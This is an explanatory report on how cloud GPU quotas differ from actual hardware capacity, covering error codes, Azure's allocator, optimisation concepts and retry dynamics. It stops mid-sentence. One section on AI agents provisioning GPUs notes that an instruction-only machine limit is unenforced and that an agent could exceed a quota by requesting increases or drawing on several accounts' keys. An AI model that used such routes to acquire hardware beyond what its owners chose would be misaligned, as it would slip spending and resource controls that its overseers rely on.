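# GPU shortages and cloud quotas: when missing hardware, not account policy, limits what can be provisioned

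## Renting GPUs from a cloud: instances, regions and quotas

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out computers over the internet, usually by the second or the hour. Some of the most sought-after machines have graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in training and running AI models. To rent a GPU machine, a customer needs enough quota, which is the limit the provider sets on how many such machines the account may run. The provider also needs capacity, meaning a suitable machine that is free in one of its data centres.

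An account can have enough quota and still be unable to get a machine. In *Unable to create VM Instance with GPU*, a Google Cloud customer, zens, had raised the account's quota for NVIDIA's A100 GPU in Google's us-west1 region, then requested one machine with one A100. The request failed with the message that the machine was "currently unavailable in the us-west1-b zone". A reply on Google's forum confirmed that the quota was in order and suggested trying a different GPU. The quota set the most the customer could use, but no A100 was available there. Another customer, abayb, in *a2-highgpu-1g VM instance is currently unavailable*, also had GPU quota but had been unable for a few weeks to get the same type of machine in any zone they tried.

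### Instances, regions and zones

Both customers wanted an instance, which is a rented virtual machine of a fixed type. A virtual machine uses part or all of a physical server and behaves like a separate computer. The type determines what hardware it includes. Google's a2-highgpu-2g, for example, has 24 virtual processors, 170 GB of memory and two A100s, and according to Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot resource availability errors*, a request for one succeeds only if all of that is free in the chosen zone at the time. Customers who train large models rent bigger instances. A single ND H200 v5 instance on Azure has eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs with 1,128 GB of GPU memory in total, according to Microsoft. Because instance sizes are fixed, eight free GPUs scattered over several servers cannot fill a request for one eight-GPU machine.

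Creating and starting such machines is called provisioning. A person can do it on a web page, and a script or an AI agent can do it by sending the provider the same request in code.

Cloud providers divide their hardware into regions, each covering a geographical area, and divide most regions into zones, which are separate data centres or clusters of them. Google's us-west1, for example, is a region in Oregon, and us-west1-b is one of its zones. Google grants quota for a whole region, but the GPUs are in individual zones. Google Cloud's *Allocation quotas* gives the example of a customer who has quota for the region us-central1 but can't start anything in us-central1-a because that zone has run out, and who might have more success in us-central1-f. Azure's hardware is also tied to location. When Kankane (2026), in *VM allocation Failing*, could not start a machine with an H100 GPU in Azure's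 US West 2 region, Microsoft's moderators attributed the failure to a lack of physical hardware there and ruled out the customer's subscription limits.

### On-demand and spot

Customers ordinarily rent on demand, which means they pay a list price, make no commitment, and decide when to start and stop. AWS bills on-demand virtual machines in its EC2 service by the second, with a one-minute minimum (*Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*). *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* (Sochat and Milroy, 2025) reports list prices of $55.04 to $92.46 an hour for AWS's p5.48xlarge, a machine with eight H100s. Leaving one running over a weekend by mistake would cost roughly $2,600 to $4,400.

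Spot rental offers hardware that would otherwise stand idle at a discount, which Sochat and Milroy put at close to 90% in the best case. In return, the provider can take the hardware back at short notice. Azure can evict a spot machine whenever it needs the capacity, according to an answer on Microsoft Learn. Spot machines therefore suit small independent jobs that can restart without much loss, but they suit a large simulation poorly because losing one machine can bring down the whole run.

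A quota does not guarantee that a machine is available. In May 2025, a customer on AWS re:Post, AWS's question-and-answer site, had a spot quota large enough for two p3.8xlarge GPU machines and was using none of it. AWS still refused the launch because, according to the accepted answer, the region was short of spot machines. Customers who cannot accept this risk can pay for a capacity reservation, which holds hardware for them whether or not they use it.

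### What a quota counts

Google counts GPU quotas in GPUs. AWS and Azure count them in vCPUs (virtual CPUs, each a slice of an ordinary processor) and limit the total number of vCPUs across an account's machines in a given family. AWS's NVIDIA machines are in its P and G families. According to the EC2 guide for AWS's China regions, a new account there starts with a quota of 5 vCPUs for ordinary machines and 0 for each GPU family, so it can't rent a GPU on demand until AWS raises the quota.

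AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase* gives the example of a g4dn.xlarge, which has 4 vCPUs. A quota of 8 vCPUs allows two of these instances, and a customer who wants three must request 12. The customer can then switch between instance types in the family without another request. A quota of 192 vCPUs covers either two p4d.24xlarge instances at 96 vCPUs each, with sixteen A100s in total, or one p6-b200.48xlarge, with eight of the much newer B200s.

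A vCPU quota only loosely limits how many GPUs an account can run, and it limits spending even more loosely. In the price list in *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026), the g6.16xlarge has 64 vCPUs and one L4, a modest GPU, for $3.40 an hour. The g7e.2xlarge has 8 vCPUs and one far larger GPU, with 96 GB of memory, for $3.36. An account with a quota of 64 vCPUs in the G family could therefore run one small GPU for $3.40 an hour or eight large ones for about $27.

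According to Microsoft's *Check vCPU quotas*, a new Azure machine must fit under both the limit for its own family and the limit for all vCPUs in the region. Google sets a worldwide GPU limit in addition to its regional limits, so an account with room for 16 more GPUs in one region but only 4 more worldwide can start only 4.

| Provider | Unit for GPU machines | Scope | Does a stopped machine still count? |
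|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | vCPUs, by machine family | account and region | No |
| Microsoft (Azure) | vCPUs, by machine family and in total | subscription and region | Yes |
| Google Cloud | GPUs, by model, plus a total for all models | project and region, plus a worldwide total | No, for the GPU quota |

All three providers set separate quotas for spot machines. AWS counts these in vCPUs too, according to its *Spot Instance quotas*. For the high-end H200, B200, GB200 and GB300, Google lists quotas for spot use and for customers who sign a long-term commitment, but marks the standard quota "Not available".

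### Why providers have quotas

Providers give two main reasons for quotas. One is to keep customers from getting unexpected bills. AWS's *Introducing Service Quotas* (2019) mentions protecting customers from "unintentional spend", and AWS tells owners of new accounts that quotas help them build up gradually and make a large surprise bill less likely. AWS's *Service Limits* (2020) also mentions malicious actions meant to run up the bill. A thief who gets into an account can do this by starting machines on it.

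Quotas also protect other customers, who share the same hardware and control systems. Google describes quotas as a way to shield its users from unforeseen spikes in usage. AWS's *Manage service quotas and constraints* also describes limits on how fast a customer may send requests, which protect the service from abuse.

Sochat and Milroy, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and have spent much time requesting cloud machines, suspect that providers have further motives for quotas, though they call this speculation. Providers can see from quota requests who wants scarce hardware, which helps them manage it. The requests also leave a record that may help the provider in a dispute over accidental spending. Manual approval slows down anyone who automates the creation of fake accounts.

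None of these reasons commits a provider to keeping a customer's usage at a level the customer has deliberately chosen. Quotas tend to rise over time. AWS raises on-demand quotas automatically as an account's usage grows, and Google tells customers that theirs may grow in the same way. Customers also request more than they plan to use, and AWS advises them to add 10 to 30%. In *Usability Evaluation of Cloud for HPC Applications* (2025), a test of scientific software on rented clusters, Sochat, Milroy and colleagues wanted 32 GPU machines on Azure but requested quota for 33 because they expected one to be faulty. One machine kept coming up with seven working GPUs out of eight, and the extra quota let them replace it. The request was sensible, but requests like it leave accounts with quotas above what anyone means to run.

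### How an AI agent comes to rent machines

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. To rent a GPU, it needs a task that requires one, a tool that can send the request, and credentials that prove to the provider that the request comes from a paying account. Usually a person gives the agent the credentials, or they are already stored on the computer where it runs.

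Cloud providers now build tools themselves that let AI agents provision instances. AWS (2025) previewed its MCP Server, which connects AI assistants to AWS through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol, and suggested provisioning EC2 instances as one use. AWS (2026) opened the server to general use in May. By then, an agent could call any AWS operation through a single tool, within the permissions set by the account's owner, and the customer would pay for whatever the agent started.

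SkyPilot, an open-source program that launches jobs on many different clouds, comes with instructions for coding agents on how to use it. In SkyPilot's published walkthrough, the agent installs the command-line program if it is missing and guides the user through setting up credentials for each cloud. The user can then type "Launch a GPU cluster", and the agent writes the configuration file, starts the machines and sets them to shut down when idle. One of the sample requests in SkyPilot's *Agent Skills* is to spread a set of training runs "across whatever clouds have availability".

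Jobs that need GPUs are often machine-learning research. SkyPilot had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, work overnight on improving a small language model's training program. The agent provisioned 16 GPUs, 13 H100s and 3 H200s depending on what was free, and submitted about 910 experiments in eight hours. SkyPilot estimated the total cost at under $300. The agent also worked out, without being told, that the H200s were faster, and began saving them to confirm its best ideas. The run shows that an agent can handle both getting and using machines, but it did not test a public cloud's quota because the GPUs belonged to two clusters that SkyPilot's team already had access to.

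Other designs give the agent less direct access to credentials. In *ASCEND* (2026), a system for running scientific jobs on computing clusters, the language model proposes actions but holds no credentials, and programs on the scientist's own computer connect to the cluster. The agents in *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) request H100 and H200 GPUs from a shared pool through a broker and return them when idle. In a small trial in *EnvAgent* (2026), an agent read a software project's files, inferred what hardware it needed, and reserved a matching machine on Chameleon, a cloud for researchers. In all three, the model influences how much hardware the job takes up, regardless of who holds the credentials.

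A quota is an obvious way to limit how many machines an agent can start, because the provider enforces it before a machine starts and the agent cannot override it. SkyPilot's 16-machine budget was a line in the agent's instructions. The agent kept to it, but nothing in SkyPilot's description suggests that anything would have stopped a request for a seventeenth machine. Permissions are firmer than instructions, but they mainly govern which operations an agent may call and are less suited to limiting the number of machines. Watching the bill is slow because, as Sochat and Milroy report, customers often cannot see what they have spent until the next business day or later.

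A quota does not fully limit what an agent can provision. An agent with permission to request quota increases can ask for more. Each quota also covers only one account in one region, so an agent with keys to three accounts can draw on three quotas. Since June, the AWS server has let an agent switch between a user's accounts from one command to the next, which AWS (2026) presents as a convenience for developers.

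Still, an owner who leaves an agent's account at 16 GPUs has at least picked a number, and can expect a request for a seventeenth to fail. The owner of the first account in this section had also picked a number, but the first request failed because no A100 was free in that zone. No one at Google had decided to refuse this customer one, and on another day the request might have succeeded. It is unclear what a quota protects against if the hardware runs out before the quota is reached.

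## Quota and capacity: two separate checks on a launch

Google, Microsoft and AWS all warn customers that quota does not guarantee a machine. Google Cloud writes that "Quotas don't guarantee that resources are always available." Microsoft writes that "Azure checks quota and capacity separately". AWS's *How do I resolve insufficient capacity errors*, written for users of its machine-learning service SageMaker, says these errors "aren't related to resource quotas that AWS applies to your AWS account". In *GPU Quota vs Capacity*, a support article from the smaller GPU cloud Crusoe, Desai compares raising a quota to raising the spending limit on a credit card, which puts no money in the account.

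Both kinds of refusal are much older than the current demand for GPUs. *Programming Amazon Web Services* (Murty, 2008) lists the errors that EC2 could return in August 2007, including two whose names AWS still uses. EC2 returned InstanceLimitExceeded when a user was already running as many instances as AWS allowed them, and InsufficientInstanceCapacity when AWS did not have enough machines to fill a request.

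### One request, step by step

When an AI agent requests one eight-GPU machine, the provider has to check the agent's credentials and permissions. According to AWS's *Error codes for the Amazon EC2 API*, AWS returns UnauthorizedOperation if the account's owner has not allowed the agent to launch machines. A customer can test this step alone by marking the request as a dry run. If the permissions are in order, AWS reports that the request "would have succeeded". A real request could still fail if no machine is free, because the dry run does not check for one.

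The provider also checks that the new machine would not take the account over its quota. This check uses only the account's own records, so the result is the same whether the data centre is empty or full.

Then the provider has to find a server. Two papers by Microsoft engineers explain how Azure does this. *Protean* (Hadary, Marshall and colleagues, 2020) describes the program that assigns virtual machines (VMs) to servers. *Kerveros* (Sajal, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) describes a later addition that estimates how many more VMs a zone can accept. Each zone has its own copy of Protean. A large zone has over 100,000 servers, which Azure groups into clusters of around a thousand identical ones.

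Before searching for a particular server, the allocator checks whether the zone has room for the request, using an estimate that Kerveros updates every minute. For each server, Kerveros divides the free processors by the number the new virtual machine needs, does the same for memory and the other resources, and takes the smallest result, rounded down. The sum over all servers is the number of such machines that would fit. Kerveros then subtracts buffers, which are room that Azure keeps for customers who have paid for reservations, for existing customers who may want to grow, and for virtual machines that have to move when hardware breaks. About 3.5% of Azure's servers are in a failed state on any given day. The allocator treats the buffers as unavailable to new on-demand customers, even while they are idle.

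Subtracting the buffers is harder than it sounds, as an example from Sajal and colleagues illustrates. Two empty servers have 100 units of room each, and Azure has promised 120 units to a customer with a reservation. A new request for one machine of 50 units arrives. There are 80 units left over, so the request seems to fit. But if the reservation is for two machines of 60 units, each server must hold one of them, which leaves 40 units on each and no place for a machine of 50. Kerveros handles this by converting the reserved machines into machines of the requested type:

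reserved room, in machines of the requested type = ⌈(A ÷ B) × x⌉

Here A is the number of machines of the requested type that would fit if there were no buffers, B is the same count for the reserved type, x is the number of reserved machines, and the brackets mean rounding up. The two empty servers could hold four of the requested 50-unit machines or two of the reserved 60-unit machines, so the reservation uses up (4 ÷ 2) × 2 = 4 places. That leaves none, and the allocator rejects the request. If the reservation were instead for six 20-unit machines, of which the servers could hold ten, it would use up (4 ÷ 10) × 6 = 2.4 places, rounded up to 3. One place would remain, and the allocator would accept the request.

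A request that passes this check goes on to the search. Protean drops the clusters that cannot host the machine type, so a request for GPUs goes only to clusters with GPU servers. It ranks the rest and keeps the best 8 to 16. Within those clusters, it drops every server without enough room and ranks the others, for example by putting partly filled servers ahead of empty ones. Protean has around a hundred rules for this filtering and ranking, and it picks at random among the top-ranked servers. Many copies of the search run at once, each using slightly outdated data about the zone, so two of them can pick the same server. Protean detects the conflict through a central record and puts the losing request back in the queue. Azure allows more than ten retries, but 99.9% of allocations need no more than three. The search typically takes about 20 milliseconds per machine. If nothing fits, Protean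 refuses the request at once rather than holding it until something frees up. Hadary and colleagues report that customers prefer this because they can quickly try another zone.

Both papers cover Azure's whole fleet and say little about GPUs. Large GPU machines are probably harder to place than most. An eight-GPU instance usually takes up a whole server, and Sajal and colleagues note that machines of that size are the hardest to allocate because they need a completely empty server.

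The papers also show that "no capacity" depends partly on Azure's own choices. Azure limits how full each cluster may get. When demand jumped at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, its engineers changed a setting to raise that limit by 1%, making room for more virtual machines without new hardware. Azure also rents out the idle part of its buffers as spot machines because it can take them back, so a spot request might succeed when Azure would refuse an on-demand request for the same machine. A capacity error therefore means that the provider has no hardware it is willing to commit to the request, though some suitable servers may be idle. The error usually has nothing to do with the particular account.

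A launch can still fail after AWS finds a server for it. AWS's *Troubleshoot Amazon EC2 instance launch issues* describes instances that shut down immediately after launch because the account has exceeded its limit on disk storage. Here, a quota stops the launch after AWS has accepted the request for the machine.

### Error codes

The customer, script or agent that sent the request learns the outcome from an error code or a short message.

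| Provider | Code or message | Type of refusal | What the caller learns | What the caller does not learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | VcpuLimitExceeded | Quota | The account has reached its vCPU limit | Whether a machine was free |
| AWS | InsufficientInstanceCapacity | Capacity | AWS cannot fill this request now | How many machines are missing, and for how long |
| AWS | UnfulfillableCapacity | Capacity | There is too little spare hardware for this spot request | Whether an on-demand request would work |
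| Google Cloud | Quota GPUS_PER_GPU_FAMILY exceeded | Quota | The limit and the region | Exactly which GPU quota to raise |
| Google Cloud | Quota GPUS_ALL_REGIONS exceeded | Quota | The worldwide limit | Whether a machine was free |
| Google Cloud | ZONE_RESOURCE_POOL_EXHAUSTED | Capacity | The zone cannot fill this request now | Which resource ran out, unless the message gives a reason |
| Azure | Quota exceeded | Quota | The subscription has reached a limit for this location or machine size | Whether a machine was free |
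| Azure | AllocationFailed | Usually capacity | Azure cannot place this machine in the region | Whether a shortage or a restriction is to blame |
| Azure | ZonalAllocationFailed | Usually capacity | Azure cannot place this machine in the chosen zone | Whether another zone has room |
| Azure | OverconstrainedAllocationRequest | Capacity, given the constraints | No available hardware meets all the conditions | Which condition to drop |

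A program can't rely on AWS's broader labels, "client error" and "server error", to tell a quota problem from a hardware shortage. Client errors are usually caused by the caller, and server errors usually come from a problem on AWS's side. VcpuLimitExceeded is accordingly a client error and InsufficientInstanceCapacity a server error. But AWS also lists UnfulfillableCapacity, a shortage of spot machines, as a client error, and RequestLimitExceeded, which an account gets for sending requests too fast, as a server error.

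The wording of the messages can also mislead. AWS's quota refusal, which a customer copied into the title of *You have requested more vCPU capacity than your current vCPU limit*, uses "capacity" for the account's own limit. A script or agent that searched for that word would mistake a quota error for a shortage. Shortage messages can also leave readers unsure whose capacity is missing. Under AWS's *How do I troubleshoot InsufficientInstanceCapacity errors*, one reader asked whether it was AWS's or their own organisation's. Google's quota messages can point to the wrong quota. According to Google Cloud's *GPU quota errors*, when a customer launches a certain security-hardened H100 machine, GPUS_PER_GPU_FAMILY refers to the quota for spot machines. A customer who then raised the standard H100 quota would get the same refusal.

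Google's capacity errors are the most informative of the three. Google Cloud's *Troubleshooting resource availability errors* explains that some include a reason, such as a lack of GPUs, processors, memory or local disks, and some name another zone that currently has room. It adds that the error applies only to the exact resources requested, so a zone without room for an eight-GPU machine may still have room for smaller ones. None of these messages gives the size of the shortage or its likely duration, though the provider may know more than it tells customers. Azure's engineers can trace which of Protean's rules eliminated a given server, and Hadary and colleagues consider this an advantage of the design because engineers can explain a refusal to a customer who asks.

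### Refusals that are hard to classify

Azure's SkuNotAvailable error can come from a restriction on the customer or from a shortage of the requested machine size, which Microsoft calls a SKU. According to Microsoft's *Quota operations guide*, Azure bars some subscriptions from certain machine sizes in a region or zone, depending on the customer's plan. Trial and student subscriptions face more of these restrictions than enterprise ones, and extra quota does not lift them. Sharma (2026), in *Azure VM Provisioning Failure Due to Real-Time Capacity Constraints (SkuNotAvailable Issue)*, described the same error without any restriction. Sharma's automated system looked up the restrictions before each launch and found none for the chosen size. It then created a network and an internet address, but the launch failed with SkuNotAvailable after two or three minutes. A Microsoft moderator explained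 that the lookup covers restrictions but not current capacity.

The lookup helps a customer tell the two causes apart. If it returns NotAvailableForSubscription, waiting won't help, and the customer has to request access. If it returns no restriction, the cause is probably a shortage, and a later attempt may work. But a shortage may also be the reason for the restriction, because Microsoft says it uses these restrictions to control how capacity is distributed among subscription types.

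Other providers' capacity errors can also have commercial or technical causes that waiting won't fix. Crusoe rents H100s and newer GPUs only on fixed-term contracts. Desai counts a server as capacity only if the customer's type of account can use it, so by that definition an on-demand Crusoe customer has no H100 capacity even if H100s are idle. Google attaches reasons to its resource errors, and one is that the zone does not support the requested configuration. Google also tells customers who get a resource error for a machine with one, two or four H100s to check that they are using a supported way of renting it. According to AWS, a customer who has paid for a reservation can get ReservationCapacityExceeded because the machine type, platform or zone in the request does not match the reservation.

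Some requests fail while suitable machines are free elsewhere, because the customer's conditions rule those machines out. The simplest condition is a named zone, and AWS advises customers who get InsufficientInstanceCapacity to try again without one. AWS also warns of capacity errors in cluster placement groups, which keep a customer's machines close together so that they can exchange data quickly. Azure customers can require that all their machines be in the same data centre, or that no one else's machines share their servers. When Azure returns OverconstrainedAllocationRequest, Microsoft advises removing the conditions one at a time to find the one responsible. Whether this is a shortage depends on the job. A training run that needs fast connections between its machines cannot use sixteen free machines scattered around a zone, but sixteen independent experiments could.

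When a customer needs several machines, some may also launch while others fail. Protean treats a request for several machines as all or nothing, so if it can't place one, the whole request fails. Sajal and colleagues found that larger requests had lower acceptance rates in one busy zone. AWS suggests that a customer who cannot get 15 instances in one request try three requests for 5, or 15 requests for 1. A customer who makes 15 single requests might get 11 machines. If the job needs all 15, the customer is then paying for 11 machines that can't start the job until the other four launch. No error code describes that situation, because 11 launches succeeded and the other four each failed for lack of capacity.

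A hardware shortage can also lead to a quota error. Providers do not have to grant more quota, and AWS tells customers that its support staff may approve, partially approve or deny a request. In *AWS limit increase denied*, a user of the fast.ai forum reported that AWS had refused to raise a quota for its G-family GPU machines because of unprecedented demand. An answer to an Azure customer in *Why are my all my GPU quota increases failing* likewise cited capacity constraints and the popularity of AI, and recommended requesting quota one to three months ahead. Two forum threads cannot establish how common this is. But although AWS kept the fast.ai user's limit low because it was short of machines, the user's next launch over that limit would have failed with a quota error, which identifies the failed check but not the reason for the limit.

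### Whether customers can see free capacity in advance

Customers generally can't see how much hardware is free before they request it. The moderator who answered Sharma in April 2026 wrote that no Azure interface shows real-time capacity. AWS, Google and Azure list which machine types they offer and where, but a listed type may have no machines free.

Azure uses Kerveros to estimate how many more machines of each type would fit, which is very close to what customers want to know. Sajal and colleagues report that the error is below 1% in 95% of cases. Microsoft does not publish these estimates, and Hadary and colleagues cited confidentiality when they left the scale off their graph of the share of requests Azure could fill. A published count would also go out of date quickly, since a busy zone can receive 2,000 requests in a second.

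For spot machines, AWS and Azure offer placement scores, which rate how likely a request is to succeed in a given region or zone. AWS's scores run from 1 to 10. A score is a forecast and doesn't reserve capacity. AWS also limits how much capacity an account can ask about, which would make it harder to use the scores to map its spare hardware. The scores don't reliably indicate whether on-demand machines are available. Azure keeps spot capacity in a separate pool, and Microsoft warns that a machine size can be available on demand when there are no spot machines.

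Azure numbers its zones differently for each subscription, so customers can mislead each other when they compare notes on shortages. If one customer reports that zone 1 has run out, the same zone may be zone 3 for another customer.

The only sure way to find out whether hardware is available is to try to take it. The moderator suggested that Sharma's system attempt a capacity reservation before creating anything else, so that it would have nothing to clean up if the attempt failed. An AWS reservation can serve the same purpose because AWS refuses it when hardware is short. However, a successful reservation costs money until the customer cancels it, and AWS also refuses any reservation that would take the account over its quota, so a customer can only use this test in regions where they have quota. In *G4 and G5 instances not available in Sydney region for multiple days*, a customer had tried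 for four days to start either type of GPU machine and had begun to wonder whether AWS had locked the account. Other types of machine started normally, and a reply attributed the failures to a shortage in Sydney. The customer could not check whether other regions had G4s or G5s to spare without first getting quota there.

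## When a quota binds and when it does not

A higher or slightly lower quota would have made no difference to the customer in Sydney, because AWS had no G4 or G5 machine free there. A limit is binding if a small change in it would change how many machines the customer gets, and nonbinding otherwise. Free capacity can change from hour to hour, so the same quota can be nonbinding in the morning and binding in the afternoon.

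### Shadow prices

These terms come from mathematical optimisation, the study of how to get the best result within given limits. A 2018 modelling guide from AIMMS, a maker of optimisation software, defines the shadow price of a limit as the change in the result when the limit rises by one unit. Its example is a factory that makes two kinds of potato chips. The most profitable plan uses only 315 of the slicing machine's 345 available minutes, so another minute would add no profit and its shadow price is zero. The plan uses all 330 of the packing machine's minutes, and another minute would add $0.33 to the profit.

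The 30 spare minutes of slicing are called slack. A limit with slack always has a shadow price of zero, a rule known as complementary slackness, which Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, in *Convex Optimization*, write as a product that must equal zero. For a quota it becomes:

shadow price × (quota − machines running) = 0

If some quota is left over, its shadow price must be zero, so a shadow price above zero means the account is using its whole quota. Boyd and colleagues also show that, for the well-behaved problems their course covers, loosening a limit whose shadow price is zero brings no improvement, however far it is loosened, as long as nothing else changes. Tightening it far enough can still make things worse.

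For a customer who wants as many GPU machines as possible, the number obtainable in one region is

n = min(q, c, b)

where q is the quota, c is the number of machines free, and b is the number the customer can pay for, all counted in instances of one type. The total is the sum of n over all regions. If a single budget covers every region, each machine started in one region lowers b in the others. A customer whose job needs only two machines has a further limit, the number wanted.

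AIMMS warns that shadow prices are of little use when quantities must be whole numbers, as with machines. An eight-GPU p6-b200.48xlarge takes 192 vCPUs of AWS quota, so a customer with a quota of 192 needs 384 to run a second one. Raising the quota to 193 makes no difference, even if the data centre has idle B200s. It therefore makes sense to measure changes in GPU quota in whole instances.

### Three regions on two days

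In this invented example, an account has a quota of four eight-GPU instances in each of three regions. Its owner can afford 20 instances, starts every one available, and stops them all at the end of each day.

| Region | Quota | Free on Monday | Running on Monday | Binding limit on Monday | Free on Friday | Running on Friday | Binding limit on Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 4 | 0 | 0 | Capacity | 6 | 4 | Quota |
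| Centre | 4 | 1 | 1 | Capacity | 2 | 2 | Capacity |
| West | 4 | 0 | 0 | Capacity | 5 | 4 | Quota |
| Total | 12 | 1 | 1 | | 13 | 10 | |

The account runs one machine on Monday and ten on Friday, with no change to its settings. At $55.04 an hour, the lowest list price that Sochat and Milroy give for an AWS machine with eight H100s, a full day costs about $1,320 on Monday and $13,200 on Friday.

On Monday the owner could raise all three quotas to 100 and still get only one machine. On Friday, one more unit of quota in East would bring a fifth machine, and a second unit would bring a sixth. East would then have no machines free, so further quota there would add none. Shadow prices are reliable only for small changes, according to AIMMS, and here the shadow price of East's quota drops to zero after two added units. In Centre, extra quota would add no machines on either day.

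Suppose the owner decides from Monday's usage that the quotas are far too generous and cuts each to one. Monday's result would stay the same, but on Friday the account would run three machines instead of ten.

The account owner can't see how many machines are free, and has to work out from the error messages whether quota or capacity is the limit. A capacity error is good evidence that the quota had room for the request, but a quota error doesn't show whether a higher quota would have provided another machine.

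An organisation that owns its hardware can set quotas that nearly always bind before the hardware runs out. Kubernetes is a widely used program that runs jobs on clusters of machines. Its documentation page *Resource Quotas* gives the example of a cluster with 16 processor cores, where one team gets 10, another gets 4, and the administrator keeps 2 in reserve. The quotas add up to 14 cores, so both teams can use their full share at the same time. If the quotas added up to more than 16, the teams would compete for the cores, first come, first served.

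*No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) describes an automatic check at Runway, a company that trains video-generation models. The check blocks any configuration change that would make the GPU quotas reserved for teams add up to more than the hardware. If quotas exceed the hardware anyway, the software admits a job because quota appears to be available, and the job then waits for machines that don't exist. Runway's engineers found this confusing to debug. Public cloud customers have no similar assurance that their quotas are backed by hardware.

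### Zero quotas, ties and overlapping quotas

AWS starts each new account with a quota of zero for every GPU family. A quota of zero always binds, because the account can't get a machine no matter how much hardware AWS adds. Raising the quota to one may not help, though. If East has no free machines, the account will get a capacity error instead of a quota error.

Two limits can tie, stopping the customer at the same number. Suppose that on Friday the quota in Centre were two, the same as the number of free machines. Raising either by one would add nothing, but raising both would allow a third instance. A customer who raised one limit at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered, even though lowering either by one would take away an instance. AIMMS cautions that shadow prices are ambiguous in such cases.

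Overlapping quotas, such as Google's regional and worldwide GPU limits, can also change which limit binds. If the account in the invented example had a worldwide quota of eight instances, nothing would change on Monday, but Friday's total would fall from ten to eight. Raising the East quota would then not help on Friday either, even though East would still have machines free.

An account's quota can be the limit for one GPU model while a hardware shortage is the limit for another. Google Cloud counts each model separately, so an account might have plenty of unused quota for H100s when none are free, yet be at its limit for T4s, an older and much smaller GPU, when many are free. A T4 request may also fail because of a quota on ordinary processors. Google attaches T4s to a general-purpose machine type called N1, which shares its vCPU quota with another cheap type, E2. A customer who runs a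 lot of E2 web servers could therefore be unable to start a T4 machine even if they have T4 quota and a T4 is free. H100 machines don't have this problem because Google requires only GPU quota for them.

Because AWS has a single quota for the P family, using older GPUs during a shortage can cause the quota to bind. Suppose an account has just enough P quota for one machine with eight B200s, but none is available. The customer starts two older eight-A100 machines instead, which use up the quota. If a B200 machine becomes available an hour later, AWS will refuse the request for it with a quota error.

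According to AWS's *Spot Instance Limits*, both running spot machines and unfilled requests for them count towards the spot limit, so a customer who leaves enough requests open during a shortage will reach the limit without getting any machines. Unused capacity reservations also count towards AWS's on-demand quotas. On Google, spot machines use the standard quota until the customer gets a separate spot quota in that region. After that, they can use only the spot quota, so a spot request can hit its limit while standard quota is unused.

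### How retrying turns a shortage into a delay

So far the account has started each day with no machines. If an account keeps its machines from day to day, its quota limits how many it can hold at once. In a region with no spare machines, the account has to wait for other customers to release theirs, so capacity limits how fast it can acquire them.

Take another invented region, where every eight-GPU machine is in use and other customers release four a day. One customer has a quota of 12 and runs a script that requests a machine every few seconds. It catches half of the machines that come free and keeps them. After t days it holds

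min(12, 4 × ½ × t)

machines, which reaches 12 on day six. Until then nearly every request ends in a capacity error, and anyone reading the log would conclude that hardware was the only limit that mattered. From day six on, the errors are quota errors. The shortage has delayed the customer by six days and has not reduced the final number by a single machine.

If the script has a 50% chance of catching each machine, six days is an average, with a standard deviation of a little over one day. The result also depends on how the quota is divided among regions. With a quota of four in each of three regions, the total still reaches 12 in six days if machines come free evenly across them. If they all come free in East, the customer holds four after two days and the quota there blocks any more.

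The customer also pays for held machines from the first day. The account holds an average of six machines over the six days, which costs about $47,500 at the list price above. A budget of $40,000 would run out halfway through the sixth day, with 11 machines running, so the budget would bind, not the quota. If the job needs all 12 machines at once, the customer gets nothing for that money. In a performance study that Sochat and Milroy cite, researchers spent $4,000 waiting for the missing machines in a cluster that never reached its minimum size.

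The result depends on machines continuing to come free, on the customer winning a steady share of them, and on the customer keeping what it wins. Changing these assumptions changes the outcome a great deal:

| Assumption | Caught per day | Most held | Days until the quota is full |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| The customer catches one in ten | 0.4 | 12 | 30 |
| Other customers win every machine | 0 | 0 | Never |
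| The provider takes each machine back after three days | 2 | 6 | Never |

The last row follows from a general rule about queues. The number of machines a customer holds levels off at the number obtained per day multiplied by the number of days each is kept. At two machines a day, the customer fills the quota of 12 only if they keep each one for at least six days.

#### Whether the customer can keep its machines

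On-demand customers decide when to stop, so whether they can keep machines for six days depends mostly on their budget. Spot customers can lose their machines at any time. On a company's own cluster, whether users can keep their machines depends on the cluster's rules. According to the Kubernetes 1.32 documentation, neither competition for resources nor a change to a quota affects what users have already created. Kafonek and Dorsey likewise note that cutting a team's quota does not immediately stop its running jobs.

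Runway does, however, take back GPUs it has lent out. Jobs in its shared queue may use whatever the teams leave idle, and when a team wants its share again, the software stops the jobs with the lowest priority. Among jobs of equal priority, it stops those that have been running for the shortest time. A user who tried to accumulate many GPUs through that queue would keep losing the ones added most recently.

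#### Whether it can win a steady share

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, distinguishes customers who give up when everything is occupied from those who try again later. *Retrial Queueing Models* (Phung-Duc, 2019) surveys the second kind. Call centres are a standard example, where a caller who finds every agent busy hangs up and redials. As the time between attempts shrinks to zero, the system becomes an ordinary waiting line. Azure's allocator has no waiting line and immediately refuses a request when nothing fits, but a customer whose script retries the request fast enough is in effect waiting in line.

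Each customer retries without seeing the others, and a machine goes to whoever asks first after it comes free, even if someone else has been trying for a week. If all the rivals together send as many requests as the script does, at random times, the script should get about half of the machines. If they send nine times as many, it gets one in ten and needs 30 days.

A real case of this kind involves ordinary processors. Oracle's cloud offers a small machine free of charge, and so many people want one that requests usually fail for lack of capacity. *I Built a Retry Script for Oracle’s “Out of Capacity” Free Tier* (ekadetov, 2026) describes getting one overnight by automating the requests, and mentions people who had been trying for days, weeks or even months. People whose scripts never succeed are probably less likely to write about them, so one overnight success is weak evidence of the typical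 wait. The machine also costs nothing to keep, so its users are presumably slow to give it up.

Retrying works less well when everyone does it. Cuesta, Jonckheere and colleagues (2026), in *Retrials in Loss Systems*, analyse a large group of servers where each request tries one at random and, if that one is full, immediately tries another, up to d attempts in all. This is closer to trying several regions in a row than to retrying for days, but it shows how one customer's attempts affect the rest. If each server has room for a single job, their equation simplifies to

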